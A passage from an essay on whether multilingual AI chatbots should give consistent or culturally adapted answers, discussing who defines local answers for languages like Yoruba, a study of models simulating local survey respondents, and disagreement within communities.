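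Neither camp has tested whether its approach leaves patients better off. Testing this would mean giving some patients consistent answers and others adapted ones, then comparing their decisions or health.

Outside medicine, the case for consistency is strongest when the user has said who she is. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* makes the same restriction. It says that adapting to the language is often appropriate when nobody has stated a nationality, and it warns that someone could use consistency training to impose one culture's answers on the rest. The man in Ibadan hasn't told his chatbot anything about himself, but he wrote in Yoruba, and a sensible reply would take some account of that.

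### Who supplies the local target

If a developer decides that advice about uncles should be local, somebody has to say what the local answer is. The World Values Survey has no separate record of what speakers of most small languages think. The developer could commission a survey, hire a few native speakers to rate answers, or rely on an official body. Each choice gives some people influence over what the model tells everyone else. Lemofouet and colleagues want African language communities to help define safety standards. This is an attractive idea, but it leaves open who would represent a community of 47 million people in three countries.

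Asking another model to answer as local people would be cheap, and Bui and colleagues tested this by giving their own survey to 11 open models. They told each model to answer as a doctor, a language technologist or an anthropologist from each of the three countries. The simulated doctors chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with 54% for the real ones. The models also got the differences between countries wrong. They favoured consistency most when prompted in English, whereas the American doctors, who mostly answered in English, favoured it least. A developer who built a local target this way would largely be feeding the model's existing values back into it.

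Even with good survey data, people within a community would still disagree. In the survey example, the answers of individuals in a district had a variance of 8, while the true averages of districts had a variance of only 1. If a model gives everyone in the district with a true average of 4 the national prediction of 7, the squared distance from a resident's own view averages 9 + 8 = 17. Better pooling can remove the 9 by moving the prediction to the local average, but the 8 would remain because it comes from disagreement among residents.

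An average might describe neither the Pentecostal accountant in Lagos nor the Muslim farmer in Benin. A model could instead explain how people in the area differ, or ask whether the uncle is in need, what the family expects and whether the man can afford to go on paying. The model would have to understand the answers in Yoruba, so this approach would depend on the same scarce data. But the developer would not have to decide what Yoruba speakers think about supporting an uncle.
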